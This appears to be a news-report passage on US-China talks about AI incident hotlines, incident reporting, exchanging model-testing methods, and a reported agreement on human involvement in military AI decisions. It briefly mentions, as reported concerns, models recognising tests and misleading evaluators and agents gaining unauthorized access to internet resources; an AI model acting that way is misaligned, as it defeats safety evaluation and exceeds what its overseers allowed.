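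The lack of a definition of an incident matters more than the difference in names. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face attack would probably meet Triolo's test but might not meet Chan's.

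Triolo also pointed out that each government first needs a domestic system that requires large AI companies to report serious incidents. Without those reports, neither government may know about an incident that it should share over a hotline. China has part of such a system in its cybersecurity reporting rules. In the United States, California's reports go to a state emergency office, and no federal AI statute requires the companies to report incidents to the federal government.

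Before the next summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be useful because models that recognize a test can mislead evaluators in both countries. It would also require some trust, but China's state security minister had warned in September that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger Chinese infrastructure, and Bessent later spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks.

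Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes a narrower version from the same interview, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The narrower version would not cover smaller operations. VOA did not find the agreement in any of the statements released after the talks, so no written text settles which version the leaders meant. Xinhua reported only a more general remark by Xi that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In 2024, Xi and President Biden had put a more limited point in writing, that people should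 control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes this as a new move for a president who had resisted regulation, but does not report what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. The leaders were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.
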